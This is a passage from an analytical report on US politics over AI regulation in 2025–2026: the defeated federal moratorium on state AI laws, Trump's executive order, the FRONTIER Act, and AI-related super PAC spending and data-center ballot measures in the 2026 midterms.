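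Trump's neutrality let Republican senators vote against the technology companies without opposing him. Mike Davis, a conservative activist who called the moratorium an "AI amnesty" for monopolists, told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump and advised him to stay out of the fight. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, supported the moratorium. After the vote, the White House said only that Trump fully supported the bill as the Senate had passed it.

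### The laws they were defending

When the Senate voted, no state had a frontier model safety law in force. The Republicans who objected were mostly protecting other state laws, and their reasons varied with what their states had passed.

Sanders wanted to protect children. Arkansas had banned sexually explicit AI images of real people, and she said that states "cannot wait 10 years" to ban AI child pornography, according to *Sarah Sanders Joins Conservative Critics of AI Provision in GOP Budget Bill* (Adams, 2025). Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, feared losing a new child protection law, and the Texas legislature would not meet again for nearly two years. Blackburn was concerned about Nashville's musicians. Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 against AI imitations of a performer's voice, and she told the Senate that the states had protected children and copyright while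 Congress had not.

Greene called the moratorium a violation of states' rights. Dan Knodl, a Republican legislator in Wisconsin, said Congress should not put "handcuffs on the laboratories that the states are," Pluribus News reported. Other Republicans worried about jobs, according to The Markup (2025). Many still resented how social media companies had handled speech during the pandemic and around elections. Thierer, who had been on the losing side, thought this "animus" toward large technology companies had decided the outcome.

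Some objections were religious. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, told Woolf that trying to build something greater than the human mind was among the "most blasphemous endeavors" anyone could undertake. His objection comes closer to what AI safety advocates worry about, since it concerns superhuman machines. But Allen, unlike most safety advocates, would presumably object to such a machine even if its developer could prove it was safe.

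Woolf's headline uses "AI safety" for all of this, which makes the two movements look more alike than they were. Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that urges caution, separated the skeptics' concerns into "acute harms" and long-term or existential threats. She said the current wave of state policy dealt with acute harms, such as chatbots that exploit children. A legislator who wants to keep chatbots away from children has no particular reason to make developers test whether their models could help with bioweapons.

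Safety advocates and social conservatives could still work together against the moratorium. Encode, one of SB 1047's sponsors, opposed it alongside Christian groups such as the Minnesota Family Council, and their arguments were mostly about children. The Markup reported that the Teamsters, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals also opposed it. Evangelical groups had not been drawn to SB 1047, which did not threaten any law they cared about.

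### Republicans who cite catastrophic risk

A few Republicans talk about the dangers SB 1047 was meant to prevent. A bill from Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced models for risks that include loss of control. Another, from Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas and Ted Lieu, the Los Angeles Democrat who did not sign the 2024 letter against SB 1047, would require powerful frontier models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Moran, a Republican, is therefore backing a requirement that Zoe Lofgren, a senior California Democrat, objected to in SB 1047 two years earlier.

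Obernolte has addressed catastrophic risk in his own legislation, but he defended the moratorium. Paul and Johnson opposed it, and neither is known for wanting rules on frontier models. Belief in catastrophic risk therefore poorly predicted which side a Republican would take on preemption, and Hawley is unusual in combining that belief with the populist case against the companies.

Greene is harder to classify. She wrote that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years and that tying the states' hands was "potentially dangerous." Scott Wiener could have made the same argument from uncertainty, but Greene didn't connect it to any particular danger or rule.

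By September 2026, after AI company leaders had called for a slowdown, Republicans who took the danger seriously had to contradict Trump, who called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy." Tillis, the only senator who had voted to keep the moratorium, rejected that description, although he wanted the industry to lead in writing any rules. Hawley more cautiously told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it."

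### Trump's executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again that winter, seeking to add it to the annual defense bill with Trump now openly on their side. Hawley called the measure "a terrible provision," Michigan Public (2025) reported, and Republican leaders left it out in early December. Thune said both sides were "kind of dug in," according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

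Trump then acted without Congress. His order of December 11, 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also required a review of existing state laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from states whose laws the administration opposed, as AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarizes. Cruz attended the signing, where Trump said developers needed "a central source of approval," according to Hendrix's *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (2025). SB 1047 had not required developers to get government approval before releasing a model.

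Trump's AI executive order could not cancel a state law by itself. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican who was preparing his own AI rules, said so on X, adding that Congress could "theoretically" do it. Spencer Cox, Utah's Republican governor, had asked for a different order that left state laws alone. Bannon told Axios that Sacks was "completely" misleading Trump about preemption (*States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order*, 2025).

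Republicans in Congress were quieter than the governors, who had their own state laws to defend whether the threat came from Congress or from Trump. The day after the signing, Beecher Local's *GOP lawmakers silent on Trump's EO punishing state AI guardrails* (2025) reported that Hawley, Ron Johnson and two House Republicans who had fought the moratorium had not commented. One day's silence is weak evidence, especially since legislators don't vote on executive orders. But Hawley had criticized the defense provision only days earlier, and he may have found it easier to oppose a clause in a bill than an order Trump had signed.

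An earlier draft of the order, leaked in November, had a more combative tone and contained no exceptions, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen. The final version called for a federal law that would override state AI laws on most subjects but leave those on child safety alone. This exception answered the objection Sanders and Paxton had made most often, but it would not protect a law like SB 53. If Congress adopted it, many of the Republicans who had saved state AI laws in July would have less reason to save California's.

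### Federal rules in exchange for preemption

Obernolte, a Republican, had told the committee in 2025 that a federal law would follow the moratorium. In June 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that combined the two. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page Great American AI Act would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year. SB 1047 had called for audits only once a year.

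House Democrats rejected the bipartisan draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Ten days after the draft's release, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported that industry, civil society and labor groups had all opposed it.

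The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the part on frontier models and introduced it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. It would override less state law than the draft, and Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the new version, according to Capitol Releases.

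*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Representative Obernolte's office, lists three sponsors from each party, including Scott Peters, who had signed the letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047. Peters and his cosigners had argued in 2024 that Washington should handle the issue, so sponsoring a federal bill was consistent with his earlier position, but he was also supporting independent audits, which SB 1047 had required.

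Safety groups disagreed about the bargain. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, called the bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" and praised its narrower preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation. California's SB 53 gives them one, so the bill might have left employees there with a nominally stronger federal law but fewer ways to report violations.

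LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the bill still in committee. In the Senate, Cruz was negotiating over a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that those talks had stalled by late September. Cantwell had said she would oppose overriding the states if the federal standard was too weak. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought the companies could "self-regulate."

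### Who had moved since 2024

| Group | On SB 1047 in 2024 | On preemption in 2025 and 2026 | Moved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Conway and others against | Andreessen backed the moratorium | No |
| Democrats in Congress | Nine Californians against, most others silent | Every senator voted against the moratorium; members divided over the 2026 bills | Yes, toward defending state laws |
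| Unions | SEIU, the actors and a few others in favor | Teamsters against the moratorium; several unions against the June 2026 draft | No, but more took part |
| Safety groups | In favor | Against the moratorium, divided over the FRONTIER Act | Some, toward a federal bargain |
| Republican populists | Almost absent | Led the Republican resistance to the moratorium | Yes, they joined |

Marc Andreessen and Sam Altman of OpenAI both favored the moratorium, according to *US Senate removes controversial ‘AI moratorium’ from budget bill* (Bellan, 2025). Their companies had also opposed SB 1047.

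The Democrats' shift is smaller than it looks, because opposing a Republican provision in a Republican budget bill was an easy vote. Legislators can also consistently defend a state's right to regulate AI while disliking a particular state bill. Josh Becker, who had voted against SB 1047 in California's Senate, welcomed the moratorium's defeat and told The Markup that states needed flexibility until there was a strong federal standard.

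### Blocking a ban and agreeing on a rule

The opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws may be unable to agree on a federal standard. In opposing it, each could defend their own state's laws without endorsing any other state's. Paxton wanted Texas to stay a "light touch" state, while Bernie Sanders, another opponent, wanted far more regulation. Congress would have to choose between these positions to write a federal law. The Associated Press doubted in July 2025 that even Republicans could agree on a standard, and the reaction to Obernolte and Trahan's draft a year later seemed to confirm that doubt.

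Preemption makes agreement even harder. The industry would accept a federal law mainly to get rid of state laws, so opponents of the moratorium would have to give up part of what they had won to get a national rule. The FRONTIER Act shows that negotiation can reduce this problem, since narrowing its override of state laws won over at least one group in seven weeks. Congress has also passed smaller laws, such as the Take It Down Act against nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, which passed in the spring of 2025 with wide support in both parties. Cruz, who championed the moratorium, was a leading sponsor of the act.

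The coalition was not solely to blame for the lack of a federal law. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill in September 2026, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Republican leaders controlled the schedule, and Trump opposed new restrictions. The populists and Democrats who had defeated the moratorium never got to vote on a rule for frontier models, so nobody knows how many would have supported one.

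Congress had still not overridden state AI laws by early December 2026. The administration was relying on the executive order and the courts, where the Justice Department had joined xAI's suit against Colorado. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that EPIC had contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since the order.

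Democrats will control Congress from January, which makes another moratorium without federal rules unlikely. Many of them want to go much further than SB 1047 did. In a letter to the candidates for majority leader, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked for a plan covering outside evaluation of models and the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He also suggested a select committee on AI and a possible ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. The letter does not mention state laws, so it is unclear how a federal law written by Democrats would treat them.

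Democrats will still need Republican votes to pass a national safety law. Hickenlooper expected his party to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans, the same number they needed to defeat the moratorium in 2025. Hawley would be an obvious first choice for a law on testing, but Paul and Johnson opposed the moratorium to keep Washington from overruling the states, and they might see a national safety law as another attempt to do that. If Trump vetoed the bill, Democrats would need at least 11 Senate Republicans and two thirds of the House to override him.

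## AI money and voters in the 2026 elections

The November 2026 elections, which gave Democrats control of Congress, were the first national elections in which rival camps spent heavily over AI policy. Some donors had also taken part in the fight over SB 1047. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz helped fund the largest industry network, and Anthropic helped fund its main rival. A third set of groups, closer to unions and the Democratic Party, tried to make the industry's money a liability for politicians who benefited from it.

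### Who paid for what

The industry network Leading the Future started in August 2025. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The institute is linked to Higher Ground Labs, which invests in campaign technology for Democrats, so its judgments about Republicans and investors deserve some caution.

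The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. It runs a super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. In mid-October it added a third, Building the Future, to defend data centers. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, campaigns against stricter rules and does not have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed, a newsletter by the technology critic Molly White that tracks the industry's political money.

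Josh Vlasto, one of the network's leaders, denied to CNBC that it opposed state laws as such, and pointed out that it supported New York's RAISE Act. However, the network spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the act.

Public First supports stronger AI safeguards and backs candidates from both parties. It has a Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, and a Republican one, Defending Our Values. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, said at the end of June that it had raised $80 million. Anthropic had given $20 million by then, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and Gage puts Anthropic's total contributions by November at $40 million.

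Anthropic barred Public First from spending the company's gifts on elections, Sledge reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) for The Intercept, a left-leaning news site. This limits what Anthropic paid for directly, but a nonprofit that covers its other work with one donor's money has more left over for campaigns. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's election work.

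By July, Citation Needed had recorded $15.4 million going into Public First's Democratic super PAC and $7.9 million into its Republican one. Most of the Democratic money seems to have gone to one candidate, Bores. Elsewhere, the network was probably spending at least as much on Republicans as on Democrats.

The two groups that campaigned against the industry, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, were more partisan. Guardrails Alliance drew its money from AI company employees, two unions of teachers and professors, and Democratic donors. Rob Flaherty, who had worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, led Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Gage calls both groups "AI populists" because they care more about who controls AI than about what AI might do by itself. Transformer, a publication about AI that criticized Newsom's veto of SB 1047, puts them in the same "pro-safety" category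 as Public First.

Some AI company employees gave to a different side than their bosses. OpenAI's president was funding Leading the Future, but employees of the company joined people from Anthropic and the trading firm Jane Street in funding Dream NYC, an ally of Public First. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, funded another Public First ally, You Can Push Back, while most crypto money in the election went to groups that fought regulation of the crypto industry.

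### How much they spent

Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs up to November 6, using Transformer's tracker, which is based on reports to the Federal Election Commission. The industry side spent $27.9 million and groups favoring regulation spent $44.4 million. Supporters of regulation therefore appear to have outspent the industry by more than 50%, which would be a reversal from 2024, when opponents of SB 1047 had most of the money.

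The industry figure is probably too low. White's tracker attributes $37.6 million to Leading the Future alone, across 243 expenditures. The tracker had counted $24.7 million by July, and the network then spent about $10 million on the general election (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Together, these come to nearly $35 million, excluding the primaries held later in the summer.

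The counts also differ on individual races. Transformer's tracker shows the network spending $3.2 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. White counted nearly $4.1 million, and press reports put the figure at $4.8 million.

Stan, using White's tracker, puts spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. If Leading the Future spent $37.6 million of that, the other groups, including a few smaller pro-industry ones, spent about $41 million. Supporters of regulation may still have spent slightly more than the industry, but the two sides were much closer than Gage's figures imply. The comparison is rough because the counts may not cover the same dates.

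The filings may not give a full picture either. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's analysis.

None of these totals includes most of Meta's money. The company committed $45 million to a super PAC that fights state AI bills and $65 million to two others, one for each party, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). That $110 million is more than all the AI super PACs spent on congressional races. Meta evidently thought state legislatures, where SB 1047 and its successors had passed, mattered more to it than Congress.

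### The $23 million primary

The two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, by Sledge's count, and 42 percent of it went to the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another state legislator.

Lasher had himself co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety, so his win was less of a victory for the industry than it appeared. WYSU (2026) reported that Leading the Future had not targeted him. He was expected to win anyway and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, according to Rogelberg (2026). In his victory speech, Lasher was unfriendly toward the companies that had taken an interest in the race, saying he had "some news for the two big AI companies."

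Each side gave its own account of the result in an article that Encode later reposted. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress said you "only need to spin when you don't succeed." Brad Carson of Public First, a former Democratic congressman, said he would welcome another such fight because this one had raised AI safety as an issue.

Kovacevich was right that Public First lost the race it cared about most, after spending nearly twice as much as its opponent. But a supporter of frontier AI rules won the nomination in a safe Democratic seat, so if Leading the Future wanted to keep such supporters out of Congress, it failed. It may instead have wanted to scare other legislators out of writing bills to regulate frontier AI. Nobody can yet tell whether that worked, because legislators rarely announce that they have decided not to write a bill.

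The networks did better in other primaries, but not consistently. In March, Fortune (2026) published an Associated Press report that the AI and cryptocurrency industries had "spent big and lost often" in Illinois. Think Big spent $1.43 million there on Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost, and $1.14 million on Melissa Bean, who won, according to a spending map that appears to come from Guardrails Alliance, itself one of the participants.

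In the Texas runoffs on May 26, all four candidates backed by AI money won. Two were Republicans backed by Public First, Carlos De La Cruz, who won 58 to 42, and Alex Mealer, who won 69 to 31, according to the unsigned tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Primaries are a better test of money than general elections because the candidates belong to the same party, so a national swing doesn't favor any of them. But the networks chose whom to back and may have picked likely winners, and Mealer probably did not need much help to win by 38 points.

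### Who won in November

Sledge found that, by late October, AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races. He and the campaign finance experts he interviewed took this as a sign that the industry knew how unpopular it had become. They may be right, but there is another reason to prefer safe seats. White has described how crypto super PACs spread small sums among candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards friendly members and produces an impressive success rate. Leading the Future, whose general election money also went mostly to safe seats, may have done the same.

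The table shows the results in the main general election contests listed by Gage.

| Group | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, in competitive races | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout (all Republicans) | All three lost |
| Public First, Democrats it backed | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener | All four won |
| Public First, Republicans it backed | Pete Ricketts, Carlos De La Cruz, Alex Mealer, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer | Ricketts won, the other four lost |
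| Tomorrow Together, candidates it opposed | Jon Husted, Roger Marshall, Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden, Rob Bresnahan (all Republicans) | All six lost |
| Guardrails Alliance, candidates it opposed | Husted, Flint, Buckhout, Jay Feely (Republicans); Jimmy Gomez (Democrat) | All five lost |

At face value, the industry lost every competitive race it entered, Public First did well with one party and badly with the other, and the groups that attacked the industry's allies had a perfect record. Gage summarizes that record as "11 for 11," but Husted was on both lists, so the groups defeated ten people.

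A simpler explanation is that it was a terrible year for Republicans. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won Senate races in South Carolina for the first time since 1998 and in Kansas for the first time since 1932. Anyone who ignored AI and predicted that the Republican would lose each race would have been right about all three of Leading the Future's candidates, eight of the nine that Public First backed, and nine of the ten people whom the other two groups opposed.

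Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance also targeted Republicans who were vulnerable, so they would have had a good record in a Democratic year even if their ads had changed nobody's mind. Their targets account for at most six of the House seats that Democrats gained, and Democrats took more than 30 other Republican seats without the groups' help. Showing that the ads mattered would require evidence that the targets did worse than similar Republicans whom the groups left alone.

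The Ohio Senate race illustrates the difficulty. In late October, Gold (2026) reported in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* that Tomorrow Together had announced $2.5 million in ads against Husted and Marshall. Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, although the crypto industry had spent more than $64 million on Husted's side, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Tomorrow Together's much smaller spending is unlikely to have been what defeated him.

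A Democratic wave cannot explain the defeat of Gomez, a Democratic incumbent in Los Angeles. His loss is consistent with the ads having worked, but many local factors can decide a single race.

The same caution applies to the industry's losses. Leading the Future spent more on Graham than on any other candidate in a competitive general election, and she lost. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline." The nickname may have hurt her, and the industry's money may have made it more convincing. But Republicans also lost Senate races in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Texas, where data centers were one issue among many.

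The two networks split unexpectedly in Florida's 25th District, where Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported the Republican, Singer. Moskowitz won. The race shows that both networks sought allies in both parties, and that a candidate's party did not reliably predict which side of the AI debate would pay for the ads.

Public First had more at stake in its Republican candidates than the other groups had in theirs, because it planned to make frontier AI rules a bipartisan cause and needed some Republicans in office to do it. Four of the five in the table lost, but De La Cruz and Mealer had first won their primaries, so Republican primary voters did not punish them for being backed by a group that wants to regulate AI. They lost in the general election, most likely because they were Republicans.

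### Forty votes against data centers

The industry's clearest defeat came in local ballot measures on data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 measures, with the one exception in Harwood, North Dakota. Gage counts ten states, with almost 20 of the measures in Ohio, while a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026) gives nine states. Merchant is a longstanding critic of the technology industry, but nobody disputes the number of defeats.

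The measures varied in strictness. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban on data centers into its city charter. Other measures imposed a temporary halt, while Perry, Ohio, only put financial and operating conditions on large data centers that wanted tax breaks.

These results are better evidence of what voters wanted than the congressional races are, because people voted on the question itself without also choosing a party. Nearly half of the measures were in Ohio, which Donald Trump won by 11 points in 2024. But the places that voted were not typical. A town usually votes on data centers because a company wants to build one there or because enough residents are already angry about the idea.

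Voters who reject a data center also do not necessarily want a law like SB 1047. Candidates who campaigned on data centers talked mostly about electricity prices and farmland, and the bill would not have lowered anyone's electricity bill. Blocking a data center in one town does not change how a company tests its models, and the company can build elsewhere.

The anger had been building for at least a year. In November 2025, Abigail Spanberger won Virginia's governorship after calling on technology companies to pay their "fair share" for the electric grid, and Democrats won seats on Georgia's utility regulator. Fortune (2025) called data centers a possible "sleeper issue" for 2026. By the midterms, Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races had run ads against technology companies or data centers, according to the report that Merchant quotes.

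### Whether AI is becoming a partisan issue

Politicians have started to divide by party on at least one part of AI policy, data centers. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes Newsweek's scores for every member of Congress, which run from one (skeptic) to five (booster). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, but the results on AI more generally were mixed across the parties. The gap on data centers therefore does not show that the parties have taken opposite sides on safety tests or incident reports.

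Groups that Newsweek classed as pro-AI had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by late October. Groups it classed as skeptics had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats, partly because more Republicans were vulnerable. Earlier in the year, however, White's tracker showed Leading the Future spending more on Democratic candidates than on Republican ones, counting the $8 million it spent opposing Democrats. It had spent nothing opposing Republicans at that point.

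Trump has given both parties a reason to move apart. His administration has tied its economic record to the AI industry, and Republicans in Congress find it awkward to attack an industry the president is promoting, a difficulty Democrats don't have. As a columnist put it in Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, attacking the industry "worked every Democratic muscle."

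Voters seem less divided than the people they elect. Rouhandeh reported that in a September CNN poll, more than 75 percent of Americans had fears or concerns about the growth of AI, and seven in ten opposed local data centers. Majorities that large must include many Republicans. If Republicans and people who lean toward the party are 45 percent of adults, a third of them would have to oppose local data centers for the total to reach 70 percent, even if every other American did. If 85 percent of the others opposed them, which is still very high, about half of Republicans would have to as well.

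That calculation is consistent with a real gap between the parties' voters, and it covers worry about AI and construction rather than rules for frontier models. In the daily survey, Republicans warmed to AI development after Trump's victory, which suggests that such a gap can open quickly. Still, half of one party agrees with most of the other, so the issue is not yet partisan in the way that taxes or abortion are.

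Some Republican candidates campaigned against the tech industry. Tom Tiffany, the party's candidate for governor of Wisconsin, promised in an ad to protect farms from "the bulldozers of big data." Chuck Gray, running for Congress in Wyoming, called himself the state's only protector against "tech billionaires," according to Il Foglio's *Hated big tech* (2026). *Big Tech's AI boom hits voters hard*, a column in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, warned that Republicans could lose the midterms because Democrats had "outmaneuvered them" on data centers while Trump championed the industry.

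In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. People tend to say yes when a pollster asks whether an issue mattered, and this question combined AI and data centers into one issue. The result also doesn't show which way the issue moved their votes. But it gives politicians of both parties a reason to take a position, and Republicans will have to choose between the president, who calls the dangers of AI a hoax, and voters, most of whom do not.

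Leading the Future still had just over $20 million when the election ended. It said it was committed to several election cycles and that "2028 will show who actually cares." Public First also intends to continue, but few Republicans in the new Congress will owe it anything.
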